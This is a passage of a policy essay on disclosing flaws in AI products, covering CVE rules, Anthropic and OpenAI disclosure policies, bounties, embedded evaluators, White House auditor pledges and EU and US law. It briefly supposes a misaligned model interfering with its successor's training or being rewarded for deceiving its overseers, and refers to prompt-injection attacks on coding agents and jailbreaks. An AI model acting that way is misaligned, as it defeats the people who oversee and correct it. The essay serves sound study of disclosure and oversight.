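However, when thousands of developers build on the same kit, each has to discover the danger and write a check, and some won't. Their customers suffer as a result, and those customers never saw the protocol's documentation and can't change the settings. Anthropic could have made the kits accept only approved commands by default and let developers turn the restriction off. That would have kept the design while protecting products whose developers had never thought about the problem.

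A flaw in one program is easier to resolve than a flaw in a design. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a tool that tracks changes to code, received three CVEs for flaws that let attackers plant back doors. Because those flaws were in a single product, its owner could repair them.

A vendor that says a reported behaviour is intended shifts risk to users if they could not have known about the behaviour or could avoid it only by giving up the product. If the vendor still believes the design is right, it should publish its reasons and the precautions users need to take. Keeping the finder's report confidential then makes little sense, since the vendor has said there is nothing to fix.

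### Who assigns a CVE

The CVE programme lets several hundred organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, assign most CVE identifiers. Many are vendors, including Microsoft, Google, GitHub and OpenAI, that cover their own products. GitHub also assigns identifiers for open-source projects that request them. CERT/CC can assign them for cases it coordinates, and MITRE, the non-profit that runs the programme day to day, handles products that nobody else covers.

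A vendor with this authority decides first whether a flaw in its own product gets an identifier. This is practical because the vendor knows which versions are affected, but it also gives the first decision to companies that would prefer no publicity. A finder who disagrees can dispute the decision through the programme.

Under the CVE programme's rules, rewritten in 2024, a numbering authority must not decide whether to assign a CVE based only on the type of technology, and the rules name cloud services and AI as examples. A flaw in a hosted chatbot can therefore have a CVE, and the record carries a label showing that the product exists only as a hosted service. But the rules do not require vendors to assign a CVE to every flaw in a hosted product, and vendors' practices differ.

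| Kind of flaw | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| In software that customers install | Assigns a CVE | Generally assigns one if the flaw is exploitable and important |
| On the company's own servers | Has assigned CVEs to critical flaws since 2024, even if customers need do nothing | Generally does not |

OpenAI's policy also excludes misconfigurations, extra layers of protection, and model behaviour such as jailbreaks and hallucinations. A flaw like EchoLeak in ChatGPT would probably get no CVE, because OpenAI would fix it on its own servers. Guan's finding would have had a better chance of getting one if OpenAI had made the agent, because projects choose which version of the agent they run, but OpenAI could still have called the flaw a misconfiguration.

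There are good reasons not to give every AI failure a CVE number. A CVE record normally lists which versions are affected and which version is safe. A model that gives a harmful answer to one wording in fifty has no safe version to list, and a separate record for every successful prompt would make it harder to find the records that people can act on.

The case for issuing a CVE is strong when users need to act on a flaw. Without a CVE, security scanners do not flag the old version, and a company's security team has no entry to assign, track and close. A buyer comparing two products cannot see that one had a critical flaw last year. Users may also not check whether their keys were stolen before the fix. Updating the agent does not cancel a key that someone has already copied, so a project that updates for some other reason could stay exposed for months.

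For hosted products, the vendor should publish at least an advisory whenever an attacker could have reached customers' data, even if its logs show no theft. Customers may have their own records to check or their own duty to inform people. Microsoft's practice here is better for customers than OpenAI's, and it takes the vendor little extra work.

### What AI companies do when they are the finders

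Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also use AI to find vulnerabilities in other people's software. Their handling of these findings shows how they behave when they want a flaw fixed but someone else controls the repair.

| | When outsiders report to the company | When the company reports to others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: date of publication | After Anthropic's written confirmation, with no time limit | After 30 or 45 days, for reports made from January 2027 |
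| Anthropic: telling a third party | Also only after written confirmation | Aims to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply |
| OpenAI: date of publication | To be agreed once a fix or sufficient mitigation is in place | No fixed date, and usually only with the vendor's consent |
| OpenAI: if the vendor stalls | Its CVE policy sets no limit | May publish without consent |

Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company takes a case to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if the vendor doesn't respond. But its bounty rules tell finders not to reveal even the existence of a flaw to a third party, and the February 2025 version of its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* has a similar rule. Read literally, these rules mean that a finder who took an unanswered report about Anthropic to a coordinator could lose the company's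 promise not to take legal action. Anthropic does state that finders may report similar vulnerabilities to other companies.

Anthropic could defend part of the difference. It mostly reports flaws in open-source software, which users can patch themselves, while they can't patch a hosted chatbot. But this defense doesn't cover Claude Code or the GitHub agent, which people run on their own machines or projects. Anthropic could give finders a date for those products and let them contact a coordinator about any product.

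OpenAI's terms for the bugs it reports and the bugs reported to it are closer to each other, since it sets no deadline for either. OpenAI explains in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that AI will find more bugs of growing complexity, which may take more cooperation and time to resolve. However, its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) lets it publish without consent if a vendor can't be reached or has not acted with appropriate diligence, or to protect the public interest. Finders who report to OpenAI would benefit from having the same exceptions in writing.

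Confidentiality has also caused trouble among Anthropic's partners. Tech Brew reports that members of Glasswing, a programme with around 50 companies and the Pentagon, at first worked under confidentiality agreements they had requested. The agreements helped each member at the start but began to keep useful warnings from everyone else, and Anthropic later let members share findings and good practice with other companies and the public.

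### Anthropic's record as a finder

Anthropic publishes running totals of the vulnerabilities that its models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported after this check | 1,862 |
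| Reported directly, without this check | 3,225 |
| **Total reported** | **5,087** |
| Acknowledged by the software's maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Only 12% of the reported findings were known to have a patch, but this figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic may have sent many of the reports only a few weeks earlier, and the totals don't show how old each report is. Some of the 3,225 unchecked findings may not be vulnerabilities. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they examined, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix. By contrast, curl's maintainers accepted only five of the 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner as vulnerabilities.

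Nearly two-thirds of the reports went out without the independent check, which is also in tension with Anthropic's policy that a human researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed every report it sends. Some maintainers had asked for the raw findings, and Anthropic's own staff may have reviewed other reports.

Anthropic's findings had received 230 CVEs and 503 GitHub advisories, with some findings counted under both. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, so some projects have fixed flaws without announcing them. Users of those projects are in much the same position as users of Anthropic's GitHub agent.

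Anthropic has been more lenient with deadlines than its policy suggests. Nearly three weeks after the dashboard opened, the security company VulnCheck complained that ten findings were still unpublished after the 90-day deadline. In November 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity findings were still overdue and gave the maintainers another 30 days. The delay may have protected users, but a maintainer who sees deadlines pass without consequence has less reason to meet the next one.

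For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the report's text. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but if Anthropic later publishes the report, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that nobody has altered it. The list had 7,349 entries in November, and outsiders can use it to see how many findings remain unpublished. AI companies would do well to do the same for reports about their own products, and a finder could publish a hash to prove what they knew and when.

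### OpenAI's five stages

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* announced a plan for handling critical flaws in software that many other products rely on. The plan came out of a two-month effort to repair two vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used by more than 70% of websites, by some estimates. The security company Calif found one of them with an OpenAI model, and another company, Wiz, independently found both.

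Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out the five stages:

1. The maintainers, finders and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use AI to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that need time to protect others, such as hosting companies, get early notice.
3. The group brings in governments.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
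5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

The maintainers decide who learns of a flaw before the public does. OpenAI's criteria are an organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep a secret. Telling some organisations early is sensible for software like PHP, because a hosting company can block attacks on thousands of sites before their owners have installed the fix. However, each additional organisation could leak the information, and the owners of small websites are the last to learn of the flaw.

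The PHP case shows how hard public disclosure is. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, calls the early work a model of cooperation but writes that the process broke down at publication. Companies rushed to install the patches, though early notice had at least let many sites go offline beforehand as a precaution.

The shop would want a smaller version of this for its chatbot. If a finder told the model's maker about an attack that worked on every product built on the model, the maker could privately warn the businesses selling those products before publishing, because it knows who its paying customers are. The maker of a freely downloadable model doesn't know who uses it, so it would have to rely on a public warning.

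### What this means for fixed deadlines

The PHP case supports both sides of the argument over deadlines. Two companies found the same flaw at around the same time, which is what Silvanovich and Anthropic fear attackers will increasingly do. But the repair took about two months, with help from OpenAI, Wiz and the network company Cloudflare. That is longer than Anthropic's new 30-day deadline for critical flaws plus the 14-day extension it may grant a vendor who is making progress, though Anthropic allows more time in exceptional cases.

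OpenAI has asked maintainers and researchers how long the disclosure period should be, and hasn't settled on an answer yet. Leaving it open helps a small team of volunteers working hard on a fix, but also a vendor who hopes the finder will lose interest. A finder without OpenAI's reputation has few ways other than a deadline to press such a vendor.

A fixed deadline with rare, public exceptions seems the better default. Project Zero has made only five exceptions in 12 years, and it records them publicly. Under its policy, if a vendor releases a patch on day 47, the details stay private until day 90, so a faster patch gives users more time to install it. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, regardless of when the patch arrives.

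For AI products, the deadline should be stricter for publishing the warning than for publishing the attack. On the agreed day, the finder could publish the name of the product, the damage an attacker could do and the settings that reduce it, while holding back the planted text. Users of the three GitHub agents could have restricted the agents' tools and credentials without seeing a working attack. This would not protect everyone, since a skilled attacker may guess the rest from the description. But users could act, and the vendor could no longer delay the warning by arguing that the model's weakness has no complete fix.

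### When a vendor does not answer

A finder should choose a publication date before reporting the flaw to the vendor, and include that date in the report. CERT/CC's 45 days and Project Zero's 90 are both defensible starting points for how long to wait before publishing.

1. **Try another route.** The first message may have gone to an unread inbox. The finder can use the vendor's security.txt file, its platform page or the maker of the underlying model, and should keep a record of each attempt.
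2. **Contest a refusal with evidence.** GitHub reopened Guan's report after he showed that his attack defeated a protection that GitHub had built. A count of successes, or a test account's stolen data, may do the same.
3. **Ask for mediation.** If the report went through a platform, its staff can chase the vendor.
4. **Go to a coordinator.** A message from CERT/CC is harder to ignore than one from a stranger.
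5. **Request a CVE elsewhere.** If the vendor assigns its own identifiers and refuses, the finder can dispute this through the CVE programme.
6. **Publish a limited warning.** It should explain the risk and the precautions, and leave out the working attack and any real person's data.

The finder needs to read the programme's terms before taking the last three steps. Under terms like Anthropic's, a finder who contacts a coordinator without permission could lose the safe harbour, and the private jailbreak programmes forbid publication altogether. Someone who wants to keep the right to publish should check that the terms allow it before joining, and may prefer to report through a coordinator from the start and give up the reward. The vendor's terms of service and the law would still apply.

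A finder should never offer silence in exchange for money, even if the vendor has behaved badly. Under Anthropic's rules, anyone who makes threats or demands payment as a condition of disclosure loses legal protection, and a court could treat the demand as extortion. It is safer to state the publication date once, without mentioning a reward, and then keep to it.

Waiting 45 days makes little sense if attackers are already using the flaw. Project Zero and Anthropic both use a seven-day deadline in that situation, and a finder can cite their policies when telling the vendor that users need a warning within a week.

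## Does responsible AI begin with product owners who invite outside testers?

Most large AI companies publish principles about safety and fairness. Advocates of disclosure would judge a company by what it does when a stranger finds something wrong with its product. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Only the product owner can change the product.
2. The owner cannot foresee every way the product will fail.
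3. Outsiders find flaws that the owner's staff miss.
4. So an owner who does not invite and answer outside reports is not acting responsibly, whatever principles it publishes.

Several people have argued for parts of the view that responsible AI begins with product owners who invite outside testers. According to Stanford HAI, Longpre and his co-authors think in-house teams and pre-approved contractors have proved inadequate. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) comes closest to the full conclusion because it compares companies' conduct with their promises. In July 2023, leading AI companies pledged at the White House to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". Nearly a year later, Klyman and colleagues wrote that few had done so.

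HackerOne also argues for outside testing. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets write that in-house evaluations can miss critical flaws, and they recommend bounties like the one HackerOne runs for Anthropic. HackerOne sells that service, so its word alone should not settle the matter. But OpenAI, which would be a buyer, agrees in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments "protect against blind spots". None of these writers claims outright that a company without a reporting programme is irresponsible, so that claim needs a separate defence.

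### Who can change the product

The claim that only the owner can change the product is nearly true for a hosted chatbot. Users of Meta AI, for example, could not have added the missing ownership check themselves.

It is less true of other products. Volunteers can patch open-source software, and anyone who downloads a model can retrain it or put a filter in front of it. Control can also be split. The shop can stop its chatbot from sending email, but only the model's maker can make the model harder to fool. A more accurate version of the argument is that whoever controls the faulty part has to be reachable. This gives the duty to more companies than the original argument does, including the shop, even though it has never trained a model.

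### What staff can foresee and what outsiders find

Few people dispute that product owners cannot foresee every failure. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, and staff hold 10,000 test conversations before release. They have about a 10% chance of seeing the failure (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). If the public holds ten million conversations a day, the failure will occur about 100 times a day. Klyman and colleagues add that the product keeps changing after release, so earlier tests go out of date.

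This is a good argument for watching a product after release, but an owner could do some of that without outsiders by monitoring its own logs. Inviting reports is necessary only if outsiders notice things that staff with full access to the logs would miss.

Hodkasia's and Guan's discoveries are examples, but they cannot show how often staff miss something, because companies rarely publish what their staff catch. Web browsers provide a better measure. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Bounty reports accounted for about a quarter of the vulnerabilities patched in each browser. Both browsers had skilled security teams, so outsiders added a lot even where the staff were good, though the staff might have found some of those flaws later.

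HackerOne, the leading seller of outside testing, now thinks that its customers' main difficulty is fixing vulnerabilities rather than finding them, and AI tools may be the reason. In *What You Need to Know About the New AI Executive Order*, under the heading "Discovery is No Longer the Problem", Cohen reports that submissions on HackerOne rose 92% in a year, faster than organisations can respond. A notice on HackerOne's blog gives the rise as 76% and the growth in unresolved critical flaws as 25-fold. The two figures for submissions presumably cover different periods.

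If Cohen is right, an owner with a long list of unfixed flaws would protect its users better by hiring an engineer than by inviting another hundred finders. The owner's staff can run the same scanning tools as the finders to detect conventional vulnerabilities, such as a missing ownership check. Outsiders probably keep their advantage longer in spotting bad output. Someone who lives on a housing benefit, for example, is more likely than a scanner to notice that a council's chatbot has misstated the rules for it.

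### What studies of ordinary software found

The argument also assumes that reports lead to repairs. The best-known evidence comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang. It used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a site that tracked vulnerabilities, to compare how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

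Suppose, for example, that a vendor has a 2% chance of releasing the patch on any given day, so the average wait is 50 days. If publication raises the chance to 5%, the average wait falls to 20 days. The study was observational, so flaws that became public early may have differed in other ways from those that did not. Results were consistent in a second data set, which makes it less likely that the finding was a quirk of the first.

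Walshe and Simpson's *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* (2020) used data from two bounty platforms and found that running an average programme for a year cost less than hiring two more software engineers. Finifter and colleagues similarly found that each browser's programme cost about as much as one member of its security team. Neither comparison accounts for the flaws that extra engineers would have prevented. An engineer who redesigns a login system, for example, may prevent fifty flaws, which would then never appear in bounty records.

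These results apply quite well to ordinary flaws in AI products, such as the one in Meta AI, but less well to flaws in the models themselves.

Arora and colleagues measured the effect of publication, which the private jailbreak programmes forbid. A vendor that controls whether and when findings are published feels little of the pressure that sped up those patches. They also measured success by a patch with a release date, which doesn't exist when retraining makes a model somewhat more resistant to an attack. Reports about models also take more work to check, because staff have to repeat the attack many times.

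No one seems to have done an equivalent study of AI vendors yet. Piao and colleagues recorded what vendors promise to accept and pay for, not whether their products became safer. A useful study would compare how long the same kind of flaw stays exploitable at vendors with and without a programme.

### Bounties as a substitute for careful design

Bounties usually begin once a product is on sale, when any flaw already puts users at risk. A company could treat outside testers as cheap quality control, releasing a carelessly built product and paying a few hundred dollars for each mistake they find.

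Some of the worst risks may also arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points to the period when a company uses a new model internally. A misaligned model might, for instance, interfere with the training of its successor. Apollo argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the recent Hugging Face incident, an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells and performs this kind of evaluation, so like HackerOne it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing is hard to deny because the public cannot test an unreleased model.

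Defenders of bounties can reply that nobody proposes them as a replacement for secure design. Anthropic has also invited testers to attack safeguards before deployment. Still, the objection counts against saying that responsible practice "begins" with outside testing, because deciding what the chatbot should be able to read and send comes first. If a company pays for a fifth report of the same kind and makes another small patch when a change in permissions would have ended the problem, it is fair to conclude that it is using its bounty as a substitute for secure design.

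### Harms that are hard to demonstrate

A finder who wants to be paid will look for flaws that are easy to prove. It takes an afternoon to show that an agent leaked a file, but showing that a hiring assistant ranks women lower takes hundreds of invented CVs and some statistics, and most programmes would then reject the report as out of scope. This partly explains the mismatch between what vendors accept and what people complain about.

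The US government has made the same distinction. Klyman and colleagues note that Congress told the Defense Department to create a bounty for the AI models it was adopting, but only for security vulnerabilities. They drafted an amendment to add "unsafe model behaviors".

A company can pay for reports of bias if it decides how to judge them. Cha, Lugo and Tan, in *Ethical Hacking Practices Prove Successful in Building Trusted AI Products*, describe a contest at the software company Salesforce. Employees tested an AI tool that writes code, and the company scored their reports on bias, safety and privacy. Some employees explored whether the tool's code for predicting what customers would buy gave undue weight to gender. Salesforce staff then ran more tests, hired an outside firm to try to provoke biased or toxic output, and added guardrails. Salesforce says the guardrails cut problematic responses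 to hostile prompts by 90%.

That figure is Salesforce's own, and its staff wrote many of the prompts. The contestants were also employees, so the contest is stronger evidence that a bounty can cover bias than that outside testers are needed. Its most useful lesson is the value of a scoring rubric, which saves the organiser from having to decide after each report whether bias counts.

For harms that take months to study, a grant or a commissioned audit works better than a bounty for the first person to report. No bounty pays enough to attract someone who has to track how a chatbot's medical advice affects patients' health.

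### Inviting reports and ignoring them

An owner can publish an address for vulnerability reports with almost no effort and collect praise for openness while neglecting the reports that arrive. Longpre and his co-authors complain of reports that finders email to a developer, "never to be seen again" in Stanford HAI's words.

This objection weakens a slogan about inviting testers more than it weakens the argument that the owner must answer them. Outsiders can check whether the owner does if the company publishes a few numbers each year: how many valid reports it received, how many it fixed, how long the fixes took and how many reports are still open. HackerOne could publish these for each customer that agrees. A company that closes many reports as intended behaviour should publish that number too, since otherwise it could improve its record by rejecting more reports.

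Businesses that build on someone else's model have a more sympathetic excuse, since they can't fix the model themselves. But they can still act on a report in other ways. Before signing a contract, they can also ask whom to contact at the model's maker and how soon that person will reply, and weigh any refusal to answer when choosing a supplier.

Responsible AI does seem to begin with product owners who invite outside testers, if "invite" means accepting reports and answering them. A product with no reporting channel will still have flaws, and its owner will hear about them from angry customers or attackers. But the claim is too strong if "invite" means paying the public to attack a product. A small company with a monitored inbox, a clear policy and the authority to act on reports is behaving responsibly, and may do more good than a large one with a bounty program and a backlog of reports.

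### Outsiders the company chooses

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting selected outsiders work inside their offices. These embedded evaluators have access that bounty hunters lack, including to unreleased models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, explains that the company cannot release everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic instead shows the material to evaluators, who share their evidence and conclusions. Its first embedded evaluators are six people from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. They use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

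OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary a good deal.

| Outsider | What they can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Any finder in Anthropic's public bounty | The released product | The flaw, after Anthropic's written confirmation |
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Its conclusions, with any redactions Anthropic requires |
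| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved copies and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results | Its findings, with possible redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | One report, on released models only, with possible redactions |
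| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models | Lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that, under the earlier terms, Anthropic had the right to block their review or redact any part of it. They worked only from a report that Anthropic had written, and Anthropic redacted nothing.

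Deeper access does not always let outside assessors publish more of their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give it the full report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

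This may be unavoidable, since the more an evaluator sees, the more of it will be secret. Readers of METR's report have to trust METR's judgement, much as users of a bounty programme have to trust the vendor's. But METR is allowed to tell its readers that Anthropic redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Participants in the private jailbreak programmes have no similar right. Anthropic and OpenAI could give them one at little risk by letting testers say that a report exists, when the company received it and whether it has been resolved.

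At OpenAI, the complaints are about access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, says that Transluce's access is not comparable. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give the unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

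NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. She thinks these conversations matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

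Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it can still remove confidential evidence behind that finding.

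Chosen outsiders and an open call tend to find different problems. Six evaluators with access to training records may discover that training rewarded a model for deceiving its overseers, but they are unlikely to find that a shop's chatbot reveals orders or that a model gives bad advice in Welsh. The company also knows in advance who the evaluators are and what they will study, while an open call can bring in someone with a question nobody at the company had thought of. A large developer needs both, but the shop needs only the open call.

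### The auditors promised to the White House

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also promised to hire external auditors under a White House accord signed in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed in December.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An internal team to monitor model safety, an external auditor, and a timetable for technical safety controls |
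| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for those controls, and, as an aim, a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. The order of the dates is also odd, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor would presumably check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had warned in September that talk of auditing was premature. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make structured claims that an outsider could verify. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with accounting rules, but an AI auditor will, for now, have to rely far more on judgement, which makes it more important that the public can see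 the evidence.

### What the law already requires

Klyman and colleagues report that multiple companies said they would not change their policies on outside research until a government forced them to. Governments have begun to require parts of the process, mainly for security flaws.

The broadest duty comes from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks and a fuller notice within 72 hours, and they must also tell affected users. HackerOne has been advising manufacturers on how to meet the 24-hour deadline. Under the law as adopted in 2024, the wider duties apply from 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will need a policy on coordinated disclosure,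 a contact address for reports, and a process for fixing vulnerabilities without delay and announcing the fixes.

These duties would have addressed much of Guan's complaint about warnings, at least for software that customers run themselves. They fit hosted AI less well. The act covers online services that a product needs to work, such as the servers behind a phone app, but it may not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website. It also deals with weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, not with biased or mistaken advice.

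AI laws require developers to report incidents, which is different from requiring them to listen to finders. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report such incidents to the state, including finders whom the company has ignored. But the threshold is so high that almost nothing a bounty hunter ordinarily finds would meet it.

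Two executive orders from 2026 bear on disclosure in the United States. President Trump signed the first on 2 June. It lets developers give federal agencies up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before release, according to Expert Insights' *Trump’s AI Order Is a Signal for Defenders to Build Remediation Capacity* (2026). It also directed the Treasury and two security agencies to set up the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order does not require AI companies to accept reports about their own products. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure advocates disclose.io, criticises the order for leaving the large volume of AI-written reports to programmes built for the pace of human researchers.

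The other order is mainly about encryption that can withstand quantum computers. According to HackerOne, which stands to gain customers from the change, the order also moves to make disclosure programmes a baseline requirement for private companies that access federal data and systems. Federal agencies have had to run such programmes since 2020. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy supports the change because a researcher who finds a flaw in a contractor's system may otherwise have no reliable way to report it. The rule would presumably cover AI companies that sell to the government and handle its data once agencies write it into their contracts.

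None of these rules requires a company to offer a bounty or let strangers attack its model. The shop may have no obligations under any of them. But if its chatbot shows one European customer's orders to another, EU data protection law generally requires the shop to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The shop can't use that time well if nobody reads the tester's email.
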